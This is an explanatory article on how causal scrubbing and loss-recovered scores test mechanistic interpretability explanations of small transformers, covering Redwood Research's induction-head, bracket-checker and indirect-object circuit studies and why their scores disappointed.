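# Why loss-recovered tests of neural network circuits disappointed, and what researchers did next

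## Circuits, ablation and the loss-recovered score

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to work out how a trained neural network turns an input into an output by studying the numbers inside it. In 2021 and 2022 they produced a handful of detailed explanations for small language models. In December 2022 Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, California, published a test for such explanations called causal scrubbing. The test randomises everything an explanation treats as irrelevant and scores the explanation by how much of the network's performance remains. Careful explanations often scored poorly, and within months Redwood gave up interpretability research. How much this should count against the field depends on what the score measures, which in turn depends on how a language model is structured and what the test does to it.

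### A transformer as a running sum

Nearly all language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token at each position. Circuit researchers mostly describe the inside of a transformer using terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021). For each position, the model holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a code for the token there. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. The final stream is therefore the sum of the starting code and all the layers' contributions. A last matrix turns that sum into a score for each possible next token, and the scores give the probabilities.

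Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It gives each earlier token a weight, copies part of what the stream holds at that token's position, and adds the copy to the stream at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own output. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time and transforms what the stream already holds there. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they had made much less progress in understanding them than in understanding attention heads.

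### Reading algorithms off the weights

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues reverse-engineered such models by multiplying out their matrices and inspecting the results. They began with models that had one or two layers and no MLPs. In a one-layer model, they could rewrite each head as two tables over tokens. One table gives how strongly the current token attends to each earlier token, and the other gives how an attended token changes the prediction. Large entries correspond to crude rules, for instance that an earlier "keep" and a current "in" make "mind" more likely. The tables also show why the model makes certain mistakes. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay", because the two tables can't represent a three-way dependence among the earlier, current and predicted tokens.

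With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding the model to understanding a giant linear regression. The algorithm was no longer a mystery, but nobody could hold the whole model in their head. Two-layer models contained something closer to a program, the induction head. After a sequence "A B … A", this head attends to B and predicts that B will come next. It relies on a first-layer head that marks each token with the identity of the token before it.

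*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses "circuit" to mean a subset of a model's components and connections responsible for some behaviour. An explanation adds a claim about what each part computes. For example, a circuit might consist of two attention heads, and an explanation would add that one marks the previous token and the other searches for that mark.

The large hopes behind this work took shape around image-recognition networks. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that, after thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they could read meaningful algorithms off the weights. A few months earlier, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had described Chris Olah's outlook in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. In Hubinger's account, Olah hoped for something like reverse compilation, which would turn a whole network into code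 that people could read. The code might be as huge as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network, and developers could search it for dangerous behaviour before releasing a system. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) uses the same analogy, comparing weights to compiled assembly instructions. Nobody claimed to be close to reading a whole network this way. In a talk titled *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah called understanding an entire network very hard and suggested understanding portions and gradually enlarging them.

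### Checking an explanation, one experiment at a time

Enlarging the understood portions of a network requires a standard for when a portion counts as understood. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves. Their methods included generating images that excite the neurons, examining natural images that do so, rotating those images, and tracing which later neurons use the output. The most demanding of the seven was a reconstruction in *Curve Circuits* (2021), where the researchers set weights by hand according to their theory and got artificial neurons that respond much like the real ones. Even so, Olah and colleagues allowed that the neurons might also fire for some other, rare reason.

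For language models, the usual check was ablation, replacing a component's output so that it no longer carries information about the current input. Performance should fall if the component matters and barely change if it doesn't. Researchers designed new ablation experiments for each project. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum studied a small network that does modular addition. When they zeroed the frequencies that were essential according to their theory, the loss rose sharply, but zeroing other frequencies changed nothing. In a 2022 paper, Anthropic researchers removed induction heads and found that models got worse at learning from context. This was one of the paper's six lines of evidence.

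Redwood's team thought this would not scale. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an early draft of the work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues wrote that to judge a result, a reader had to understand both the explanation and the phenomenon deeply and then fall back on personal judgment. Ablations also tend to show which components matter but not what information passes through them, so researchers often did not directly test an explanation's claims about what each component computes.

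### What to put in a component's place

A transformer component has no "off" value, so researchers who ablate one must replace its output with something else. Li and Janson (2024) formally define the common choices in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resampling ablation with the component's output on another, randomly chosen input. If a component outputs 3 on half of all inputs and 9 on the other half, zero ablation inserts 0 and mean ablation inserts 6, values that never occur in normal running. Resampling ablation inserts 3 or 9.

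Zero ablation gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on an earlier one's average output as a fixed offset. They replaced outputs with their means instead. When a head that outputs names is ablated this way, its output still indicates that some name is present, but no longer which one.

*Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood Research's main post of December 2022, starts from what people mean when they call a component irrelevant to a task. They usually mean that its output holds no information about the current input that the task needs, rather than that the model would run as well with the component removed. Resampling matches that claim because the component keeps its usual range of outputs and loses only the link to the current input. Zero and mean ablation test a slightly different model. They push activations outside the range found in training, can raise or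 lower measured performance unpredictably, and remove variation the model may depend on.

The last of these is the least obvious. A model trained with parts switched off at random may learn a backup for a component M. Zeroing M then reproduces the switched-off state, so the backup takes over and M looks useless. Replacing M's output with its output on a different input does not trigger the backup, so the damage to the model's performance is visible.

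Later measurements confirm that the choice of replacement matters, especially when researchers keep a circuit and replace everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), removing the components that a tracing method had picked out gave results within seven points of one another under all three replacements. When only those components were kept, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros elsewhere and in 3% with resampled values. Zeros make the circuit look better because they also delete the components that push against the right answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a case where, under resampling, circuits look slightly specialised to the inputs that produced them, but the effect disappears under zero or mean ablation.

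Li and Janson object to resampling because it can insert false information. They argue that replacing a component's output deletes information about the real input, and may also "spoof" later components with information about a different input. To isolate the effect of deletion, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. On a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, for the median head or MLP layer, that constant did 17.7% as much damage as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. They therefore attribute most of the harm from resampling to spoofing.

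This is a good argument against using resampling to measure how important a component is, but a weaker one against Redwood's use of it. If a model made no use of the information a component carries, false information there would do no harm, so harm from spoofing is still evidence against the claim of irrelevance. The size of the score is harder to interpret, however, because it combines the effects of missing and misleading information.

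### The causal scrubbing algorithm

Causal scrubbing performs every resampling ablation that should be harmless if an explanation is correct, all at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, still lists it as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit.

The researcher first draws the model as a computational graph, in which nodes compute values and edges carry them, with the loss as the final node. The loss is the model's prediction error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct next token, measured in nats. The researcher may split a layer into its heads or group forty components into one node called "everything else", as long as the output stays the same on every input in the dataset. The researcher then draws a second graph, usually much smaller, whose nodes compute things a person can name, and maps each of its nodes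 to a node of the model. Redwood Research required a claim only about which nodes correspond, not about how a model node encodes its value.

Such an explanation allows two kinds of swap. If a model node stands for some quantity, its activation on one input should be replaceable with its activation on any other input where the quantity is the same. If the explanation treats a connection as unimportant, the activation passed along it should be replaceable with the activation from any other input.

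One complication is that a component usually feeds several later ones, so a swap intended for one route would leak into the rest. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, another Redwood paper, show the remedy in a line of algebra. A two-layer network with a residual stream computes

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

and the input x occurs four times, once for each route to the output. With a separate label for each occurrence this becomes

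f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

and an experimenter can now change the input on one route and leave the other three alone. Causal scrubbing treats the whole model this way, as a tree with its own copy of the input at the end of every branch. It works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset and keep its correct label.
2. Look at the nodes that feed the output. For each one that the explanation covers, draw a new input at random from all those that give the matching node of the second graph the same value as the reference input does.
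3. For the nodes that the explanation leaves out, draw any input at random and use its activations. A single draw serves all the left-out nodes that feed the same component.
4. Treat each new input from step 2 as the reference input for its own node, and repeat steps 2 and 3 one level further back, until every branch reaches the model's input.
5. Compute the network's output from this patchwork, record the loss against the label from step 1, and average over many reference inputs.

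In Redwood's test on a small bracket-checking model, the swaps in one run could combine as many as 51 different inputs. Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, guessed in a later review of the Redwood Research post that a simpler method would not have been enough, because scoring a whole explanation with a single number seems to require making every intervention at the same time.

### A three-node example

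An invented network takes two digits, each from 1 to 4, and predicts whether their sum is more than 5. The dataset contains each of the 16 possible pairs equally often. Node A passes on the first digit and node B the second. Node C adds them and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right answer, so the network's loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

A researcher who can't see this proposes that A detects whether the first digit is large (3 or 4), that B does the same for the second, and that C answers "yes" when both are large. As a rule for the task, this guess is right for 14 of the 16 pairs and fails only on 2 + 4 and 4 + 2.

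Suppose the reference input for scrubbing is (4, 2), for which the correct answer is "yes". Under the explanation, C's value here is "not both large", and 12 of the 16 pairs share that value. The program draws one of them, (1, 3). For A, it then draws a pair whose first digit is small, like that of (1, 3). This pair is (2, 1), so A outputs 2. For B, it draws a pair whose second digit is large, again like that of (1, 3). This pair is (4, 3), so B outputs 3. C receives 2 and 3, which sum to 5, and the network assigns probability 0.9 to "no". The label is still "yes", so the loss on this run is −ln 0.1, or 2.303.

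When both digits are large, every permitted swap leaves the answer correct. In the remaining 12 cases, the patched pair is equally likely to be any of the 12, and the network's answer differs from the label 10 times in 36. Over many runs, the average scrubbed loss is 0.563.

### From loss to loss recovered

A loss of 0.563 means little without something to compare it with. Chan and colleagues set it between two reference points, the model's own loss and a baseline:

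loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

For the baseline, they shuffled the labels so that the model's answers were unrelated to the correct ones. In the example this gives a loss of 1.135, and the explanation recovers (1.135 − 0.563) / (1.135 − 0.105), or 56%. The explanation gives the right answer for 14 of the 16 pairs but scores only 56% because the two exceptions raise the scrubbed loss in two ways. The network often misses "yes" when (4, 2) or (2, 4) is the reference input, and it sometimes answers "yes" for other pairs when one of those two is in the patchwork.

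Shuffled labels make a lenient baseline, because a confident model scored against them has a higher loss than a guess based only on how common "yes" is. With that guess as the baseline, the same explanation would recover 18%. Chan and colleagues chose shuffling because they wanted to explain why the model makes its predictions, and an explanation with no content would treat the model's inputs and outputs as unrelated.

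The percentage is negative when the scrubbed model does worse than the baseline; in the example, a scrubbed loss of 1.30 would score −16%. It exceeds 100% when the scrubbed model does better than the original, which can happen if the explanation leaves out components that work against the correct answer and randomising them removes their influence. Chan and colleagues called the figure an arithmetic aid for comparing losses and wrote that it is "not very meaningful as a fraction", so a score of 56% does not mean that the researcher has found 56% of the mechanism.

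The score can also be the same for an empty explanation and a complete one, which matters more for the work that followed. Suppose a second researcher lumps A, B and C into one node and claims only that this node represents whether the sum exceeds 5. The program may then swap an input only for another with the same correct answer. The network's answer never changes, so the explanation recovers 100%, although it contains nothing about how the network does the sum. A third researcher correctly finds that A carries the first digit, B carries the second, and C adds them. This explanation also recovers 100%. Both score far above the first researcher's partly correct explanation.

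In general, each additional claim about what a part computes allows more swaps, and each swap may raise the loss. Redwood Research's reported scores on the bracket checker fell from 93% for a broad claim about three heads to 72% once the explanation covered how those heads get their information. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note the extreme case, in which the hypothesis that every path in the network matters scores 100% by definition on their closely related measure. So a loss-recovered score can't be interpreted without knowing which explanation was tested, and two scores are comparable only if the explanations are about equally specific. Chan and colleagues preferred the more specific explanation, other things being equal, but treated defining specificity as out of scope.

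A high score for a specific explanation is better evidence, though still not proof. If two properties always go together in the dataset, the algorithm permits the same swaps for both, so mistaking a detector of one for a detector of the other doesn't lower the score. The swaps must also come from the dataset. Redwood gives the example of a passage of web text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at three others. Probably no other passage fits that description, so there is nothing to swap in, and a claim about those names goes untested.

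## 2022: Tests of the induction-head and bracket-checking explanations

Redwood's team tried causal scrubbing on two small transformers. One was a language model with induction heads, and the other was a classifier that checks whether brackets balance. For each, the team scored an existing explanation, looked for what it was missing, and scored the revised versions. The percentages from the two studies can't be compared directly because the team measured them from different baselines.

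### Finding the induction heads

The language model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in models of this type. The team labelled each head by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 1.5 is the sixth head of the second layer. They picked out the relevant heads by eye. On the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", heads 1.5 and 1.6 attended from a repeated token to the token that had followed its previous occurrence. The team took head 0.0 to be the previous-token head because it mostly attended to the previous token, though it sometimes attended to the current token or the start of the text.

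Induction helps little in much of ordinary text, so the team listed tokens after which it usually does help. For each token A, they compared two crude predictors. One used only how often each token follows A in general. The other adjusted those frequencies according to what had followed A earlier in the same passage. If the second predictor's average loss was lower by at least a small margin, they added A to the list. The test set was passages of web text ending in a listed token.

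Redwood Research always counted the actual next token as the correct answer, even where induction would get it wrong, because it wanted to explain both how the model decides when to use induction and how it carries it out. The selection of tokens still helped the explanations somewhat, since scores were lower when the team ran the same experiments on all tokens.

On the test set the model's loss was 0.160. Feeding the two induction heads a different, randomly chosen passage raised it to 0.213. The team used the difference of 0.053 as its scale, so a score of 0% means that the loss is as high as when the induction heads receive the wrong text.

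This is a much more demanding baseline than shuffled labels. The other heads in the second layer always receive the real passage, so the model predicts text fairly well even at 0%. With shuffled labels as the baseline, the gap would be many times larger than 0.053, and every explanation the team tried would probably have scored above 90%.

### The standard story and its 35%

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions and attends most to the positions where they match best. It then copies the values from those positions. An explanation of an induction head has to account for where the query, key and value each come from.

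The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose a passage has mentioned Mr. Dursley and now reaches "Mrs. Durs". In the standard explanation, the previous-token head has copied "urs" onto the position of the first "ley", where it serves as the key. The query at the second "urs" is simply "urs". The two match, so the induction head attends to the first "ley" and copies that token's identity to its output, and the model predicts "ley".

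The team turned this into three claims:

- The values come only from the token embeddings (the starting codes in the residual stream), and the first layer adds nothing to them.
- The queries also come only from the token embeddings.
- The keys come only from the previous-token head, which contributes only what it reads at the position just before.

To test a claim, the team paired each passage with another and took every supposedly irrelevant input from the partner passage. They used the same partner for every experiment, which made the comparisons less noisy but simplified the full algorithm. The claims were fairly weak, since they specified which routes through the model carry useful information but mostly left open what any component does with it. A low score therefore meant that either useful information was travelling by other routes or the attention patterns varied in ways that mattered,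 not that the heads' function had been described in too much detail.

Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90% of the 0.053, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. Tested together, the three claims of the standard story recovered 35%, for a loss of 0.194, which left about 0.034 of the 0.053 unexplained. The separate shortfalls (10, 21 and 49 points) add up to 80 points, more than the joint shortfall of 65, so the three errors partly overlap.

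The team called its first hypothesis "quite incorrect" but wasn't surprised. Before sharing the result with some of the researchers who wrote Anthropic's induction-heads paper, the team described the experiment and asked them to guess the score. Their guesses were roughly right, so at least some of the people who knew these heads best already considered the two-head explanation a simplification. Elhage and colleagues had presented it as the minimal way to build an induction head and had mentioned models that match tokens further back.

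### Four refinements

The first revision concerned the raw embeddings. First-layer heads often attend heavily to the current token, which transforms its embedding in a predictable way. The second-layer heads learned to use the transformed embedding, so the raw one is a slightly wrong input for them. The team therefore let all the first-layer heads contribute, but took their attention patterns from the partner passage. This preserves the effect of a head's average attention and removes any response to the particular text. With this change, the score rose to 62%.

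Next, the team let both queries and keys depend on the last three positions (the current one and the two before it). Before this, queries had depended on the current position and keys on the previous one. An induction head might respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as "D" and "urs" both do in the Dursley example, or might copy only certain tokens. The change brought the score to 76%. Three positions was the smallest set that captured nearly all of the effect.

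The third revision dealt with heads that attend to every copy of the current token in the passage. Heads 0.2 and 0.5 do this, and head 0.1 does to some extent. At the word "Democratic", for instance, head 0.2 attends to all the earlier occurrences of "Democratic". Every copy has the same embedding, so the head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current one. But the copies are in different places in each passage, so an attention pattern taken from the partner passage falls on unrelated words. The team therefore let these three heads and the previous-token head run undisturbed for the queries and keys, which raised the score to 91%.

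The team was happy with the score but not with the explanation, because four of the eight first-layer heads now ran as they normally do and the explanation included almost nothing about how they worked.

In the fourth version, the team restored a claim about the self-attending heads. They wrote each head's output as the sum of what it would produce if it attended only to the current token and a remainder. They took the first term from the real passage and the remainder from the partner. They used this for the queries and otherwise returned to the second version, including its treatment of the previous-token head. The joint score was 86%, a loss of 0.167. The team preferred this version to the one that scored 91% because it included more claims, although its loss was about 0.003 higher.

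| Version | Queries | Keys | Values | All together | Implied loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard story | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 0.194 |
| 1. Average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 0.180 |
| 2. Last three positions | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 0.173 |
| 3. Four heads left undisturbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 0.165 |
| 4. Self-attending heads reduced to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 0.167 |
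| 5. Special cases for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 0.166 |

The introduction to the team's detailed write-up gives the final score as 89%, while Redwood Research's main post gives 86%. The higher score comes from a fifth version, which appears only in the write-up's appendix. This version accounts for places where the previous-token head doesn't attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, the apostrophe takes up two tokens, and at "ve" the head skips them and attends to "I". The team listed several such contexts: after certain quotation marks, after "a" or "an", and at a full stop or the word "to". The attention pattern at a typical position could then come only from a passage that was also typical there, and likewise for atypical positions. The team called this rule clearly somewhat wrong because it lumps together quite different kinds of deviation, but it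 raised the score by three percentage points.

The 35% came from testing an explanation that existed before the experiment, whereas the team reached 86% after a search guided by the score, so some improvement was to be expected. In the explanation's favour, most of the changes correspond to something visible in the attention patterns. It also still rules out a great deal, because in the final version only a few positions matter and the first layer's variable attention mostly doesn't.

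However, it is not the compact algorithm that "A B … A" suggests. The team said at the outset that its hypotheses would not be fully specific or fully human-understandable. It also thought that heads 1.5 and 1.6 probably do more than induction. Head 0.2, which feeds into those heads, attends from "GOP" to "Democratic" and "Party" as well as to copies of the same word, which may support a looser form of induction over related words.

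### Two definitions of "induction head"

Earlier researchers had used the term "induction head" in two ways, and whether the 35% contradicted their work depends partly on which meaning they intended. Elhage and colleagues used the term for the two-head mechanism they had found in small models without MLPs.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, wanted to study much larger models as well. They conceded that the earlier work had been "a bit vague" about the definition and had really picked out a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Since tracing weights is much harder in large models with MLPs, they chose to define the heads by behaviour. They fed the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated, and looked for two properties:

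- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that followed the current token (or the last few tokens) earlier in the sequence.
- Copying: the head's output raises the score of the token it attends to.

Using random tokens rules out the simpler possibility that a head just copies any earlier word likely to fit next. Such a head could look like an induction head on English text, but on random tokens no word is more likely to fit than another. Heads pass the test to varying degrees, although a clear group stands out.

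This test doesn't depend on how a head finds the right place. The head might use the two-head mechanism, or match several tokens instead of one. In models that keep position codes in the residual stream, it might look up the position of the earlier A and attend to the next position. Every head that uses the two-head mechanism should show the behaviour, but other heads can show it too.

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier tokens to better predict later ones. They rated their evidence for this as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and correlational in large models.

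Much of this care disappeared when other people retold the result. Alexandre Variengien, one of the researchers behind *Interpretability in the Wild*, described the problem in *Some common confusion about induction heads* after six months of interpretability research at Redwood. A typical introduction presents induction heads as a two-head circuit and adds that they may account for most in-context learning. But the circuit is a mechanism in toy models, while the claim about in-context learning concerns heads that researchers identified by their behaviour. A reader who combines the two will conclude that researchers know how large models learn from context. Variengien had met many people who wrongly believed that the mechanism in larger models was known.

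In the first statement, Olsson and colleagues wrote that the earlier work had given a "near-complete account" of how small attention-only models function. Even this was too strong, at least for the induction heads in Redwood's model, where the standard mechanism recovered about a third of what those heads contribute. Variengien defended the mechanism as probably the best short description available, since the standard choice is likely to recover the most loss if a researcher may name only one source each for the queries, keys and values. But he couldn't say whether the mechanism was mostly true with some details missing or covered only a small part of what the heads do.

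The behavioural definition has its own weakness, because random tokens remove nearly everything else a head could use. Variengien suspected that some heads do complicated things with natural text and fall back on induction when nothing else works. Olsson and colleagues had found heads that pass the random-token test and also match words between a sentence and its translation, even where the word order differs. There are also errors in the other direction. The discussion under *Some common confusion about induction heads* mentions heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant context but score low on the tests for induction.

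Both definitions are still in use. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) introduces induction heads through the two-layer mechanism. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies them by prefix matching alone, on the grounds that the ability to copy is spread over nearly all heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found another type that copies whole words or phrases, whereas ordinary induction heads copy single tokens, so the behaviour seems to have more than one mechanism.

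### A bracket checker with a known algorithm

The second case study offered a better chance of a complete explanation, because the model did only one narrow task and the team had already analyzed it in unpublished work. The model was a transformer with three layers and two bidirectional attention heads per layer, and it classified strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Its training data included deliberately tricky strings, but the team tested their explanation only on random ones, about 26% of which were balanced. On these, the model had a loss of 0.0003 and an accuracy of 99.99%.

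A programmer might solve the task by reading the string from right to left, keeping a count that goes up by one at each closing bracket and down by one at each opening bracket. The string balances if the count ends at zero and never falls below zero. The string "())(" has two brackets of each kind, so its count ends at zero, but it doesn't balance because the count falls below zero at the rightmost bracket, which opens and is never closed.

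The team thought the model did something close to this with proportions. Let pᵢ be the share of opening brackets between position i and the end of the string. The first condition becomes p₁ = 0.5 (the count test), and the second becomes pᵢ ≤ 0.5 at every position (the horizon test). The string "())(" passes the count test because p₁ is 0.5, but fails the horizon test because p₄ is 1.

In the explanation, each part of the model has a job:

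1. At each position, head 0.0 attends about equally to everything from there to the end. It adds a vector in one direction for opening brackets and in the opposite direction for closing ones, so its output encodes pᵢ.
2. The MLPs of the first two layers convert pᵢ into a pass or a fail.
3. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the count test to the position from which the model's answer comes.
4. Head 2.1 does the same for the horizon test, combining the results from all positions.

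These are claims about what the parts compute, so they license much more specific swaps than the induction hypotheses did.

Some evidence against this tidy division of labour appeared before any scrubbing, when the team plotted the contributions of heads 2.0 and 2.1. Head 2.0's output should not have pushed towards "unbalanced" for strings that fail only the horizon test, but it did for about half of them.

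### From 93% to 72%

For this model the team used the shuffled-label baseline, which gave a loss of 4.30. The broadest claim, that heads 1.0 and 2.0 output the result of the count test and head 2.1 the result of the horizon test, recovered 88% of the loss. Earlier work had suggested that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check whether the string begins with an opening bracket, and adding this raised the score to 93%. The team pointed out that they could not have told from the 88% alone that anything was missing, since many properties of a bracket string are correlated.

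They then added the hypothesis that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the first bracket and from the output of head 0.0 at that position. This more detailed version recovered 88% of the loss, and the score hardly changed when they also specified the direction in which head 0.0 encodes the proportion.

As a check, they replaced head 0.0's output on this route with its output on a random string. If the head is essential to the count test, this should lower the score sharply, but it fell only to 84%. The team reasonably took the drop as evidence that the head matters. The small drop also means that a roughly correct claim scores only a little higher than a claim that the head plays no role on this route.

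The horizon test was harder to break down. The team drew the input to head 2.1 from a separate string at each position, requiring only that the strings agree on whether the test passes there. The score was 77%, with a loss of 3.61 on balanced strings. Head 2.1 reacts to any sign of failure, so one misleading input among up to 40 separate draws is enough to turn a confident "balanced" into a confident "unbalanced". The many draws therefore magnify errors in the explanation that would be minor at a single position. Part of the problem was that head 0.0 also attends somewhat to earlier positions. After the team adjusted the proportions for this, the score rose to 84%.

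The team made the 77% version more specific by splitting each position's input into the contributions of different layers and drawing these from different strings. A more specific explanation should not score higher, but this one scored 84%. The team concluded that the improvement was not legitimate, because mixing contributions from several strings had diluted the stray signs of imbalance that lowered the score when they occurred together.

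Redwood Research lists this among the method's limitations, since an explanation can look more accurate by breaking up correlations that would have hurt performance. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary insist on any stricter test that the explanation permits. In this case the adversary would require the contributions to come from the same string, and the score would return to 77%.

Finally, the team combined the detailed account of the count test with the adjusted account of the horizon test. The combined explanation recovered 72%, with a loss of 1.22. This is almost exactly the sum of the losses from the two halves, 0.53 and 0.68, so the errors accumulated. Redwood Research judged the claims reasonably but not completely accurate, and thought the explanation either missed some routes or slightly misidentified the properties the model uses.

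### Worse than a constant guess

After publication the team added an awkward comparison. Suppose a model ignores its input and gives every string a 26% chance of being balanced. Its loss is

−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) = 0.573

which is less than half the 1.22 that remained under the full explanation. By this measure the scrubbed model was worse than one that had never seen the string. The team said that it should probably have included the comparison from the start.

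The 72% looks respectable because the original model, nearly certain of every answer, is wrong about 39% of the time with shuffled labels, which is how the loss gets to 4.30. Starting the scale at the constant guess instead gives a very different picture:

| Explanation | Loss | Accuracy | Recovered from shuffled labels | Recovered from a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count test and horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% | 9% |
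| The same, with the first-bracket check | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| Adding how the count test works | 0.53 | 87% | 88% | 8% |
| Adding how the horizon test works (adjusted) | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
| Adding both | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |

The induction scores don't have this problem, because a score of zero meant a working language model in which two heads received the wrong input. Even the standard explanation, which scored 35%, did better than that.

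The team still thought the bracket result was meaningful. Scrubbing mixes up the information inside a model without reducing its confidence, so when the mixed inputs lead to a wrong answer, the model gives that answer with near certainty and has a very high loss, which a constant guess avoids. The team expected that a linear correction to the scrubbed model's output, fitted to reduce its confidence, would bring the loss well below that of the constant guess, but they didn't report trying it. Tao Lin, who had written the project's software, replied that such evaluations could be legitimate, but that nobody else should be expected to care about worse-than-constant numbers without very extensive justification.

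The accuracy figures suggest that the team was right about the direction. Under the full explanation, the scrubbed model still classified 82% of strings correctly, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%. If nearly all of its loss came from the 18% it got wrong, it assigned the correct answer a probability of roughly one in 900 on those strings. If it had instead been 82% confident in every answer, its loss would have been about 0.47, lower than the 0.573 of a constant guess. So the explanation preserves some information about whether a string balances. With this correction, it would still recover only about 18% of the loss gap between a constant guess and the original model, though a better-fitted correction might recover more.

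## 2022–2023: The indirect-object circuit under the same kind of test

In the same year, Wang and colleagues at Redwood explained how GPT-2 small, a general language model that has MLPs and can do many other tasks, completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, and the plausible wrong one is "John", its subject. The team generated the prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in common first names, places and objects. In every prompt, the subject's name occurs twice and the other name once.

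The performance measure was the logit difference, the model's score (logit) for the right name minus its score for the other name. Across 100,000 prompts, the average was 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The measure covers only the choice between the two names, not how the model knows that a name should come next. The right name's average probability among all possible next tokens was only 49%.

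### One prompt through the circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds all the names, removes any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Their circuit for this consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. Each head belongs to the circuit only at particular positions in the prompt. On the example, the main classes work as follows:

1. At "went", two previous-token heads record that the word before it was "John".
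2. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", while four induction heads use the record from step 1 to attend to "went". Both groups pass on where the first "John" is.
3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend mostly to the second "John". They collect this information and add it to the queries of the next group.
4. Three name-mover heads, also at "to", look for names to copy. The altered queries steer them away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its score.

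The other two classes were surprises. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is wrong. The team found eight backup name movers when it disabled all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying.

Step 3 gives the best evidence for what the heads compute. The team replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that changed the repeated name, its position, or both. Changing only the position lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while changing only the name lowered it to 1.77. Changing both lowered it to −3.16, so the model now favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary". The heads therefore pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position has the larger effect.

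Other parts of the account had weaker support. The team lacked time for some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads, didn't know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and didn't explain what the MLPs do. The MLPs matter, since disabling every MLP after the first layer lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

### Three criteria

Wang and colleagues disabled heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that used the same template but three different names, so that no name was repeated. They had first averaged over ordinary task prompts, and removing the duplicate-token and induction heads had seemed to have little effect. Every task prompt repeats a name, so the average output of these heads still indicated a repetition.

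The first criterion, faithfulness, requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the full model. Disabling every head outside the circuit while leaving all MLPs running lowered the logit difference by 0.46, to 87% of the full model's.

This score can miss whole mechanisms. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough for the task. A researcher who finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score. The second criterion, completeness, is meant to catch this by requiring the circuit and the full model to perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both. In the example, removing all the heads in the known circuit leaves nothing of that circuit, but the full model can still do the task using the other one.

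Twenty-six heads have about 67 million possible subsets, so the team could try only a few. The gaps were small when it removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. The team then searched for sets that produced large gaps by repeatedly drawing several heads at random and removing the one that widened the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the intact model's preference for the correct name over the other. One set found this way consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The large gaps showed that the circuit was incomplete, but the team could not interpret the sets and so did not know what was missing.

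The third criterion, minimality, requires every head to make a difference in at least one situation, for instance when the other heads in its class have been removed. All 26 heads passed, but their contributions ranged from about 1% of the original logit difference for two backup heads to about 37% for one duplicate-token head.

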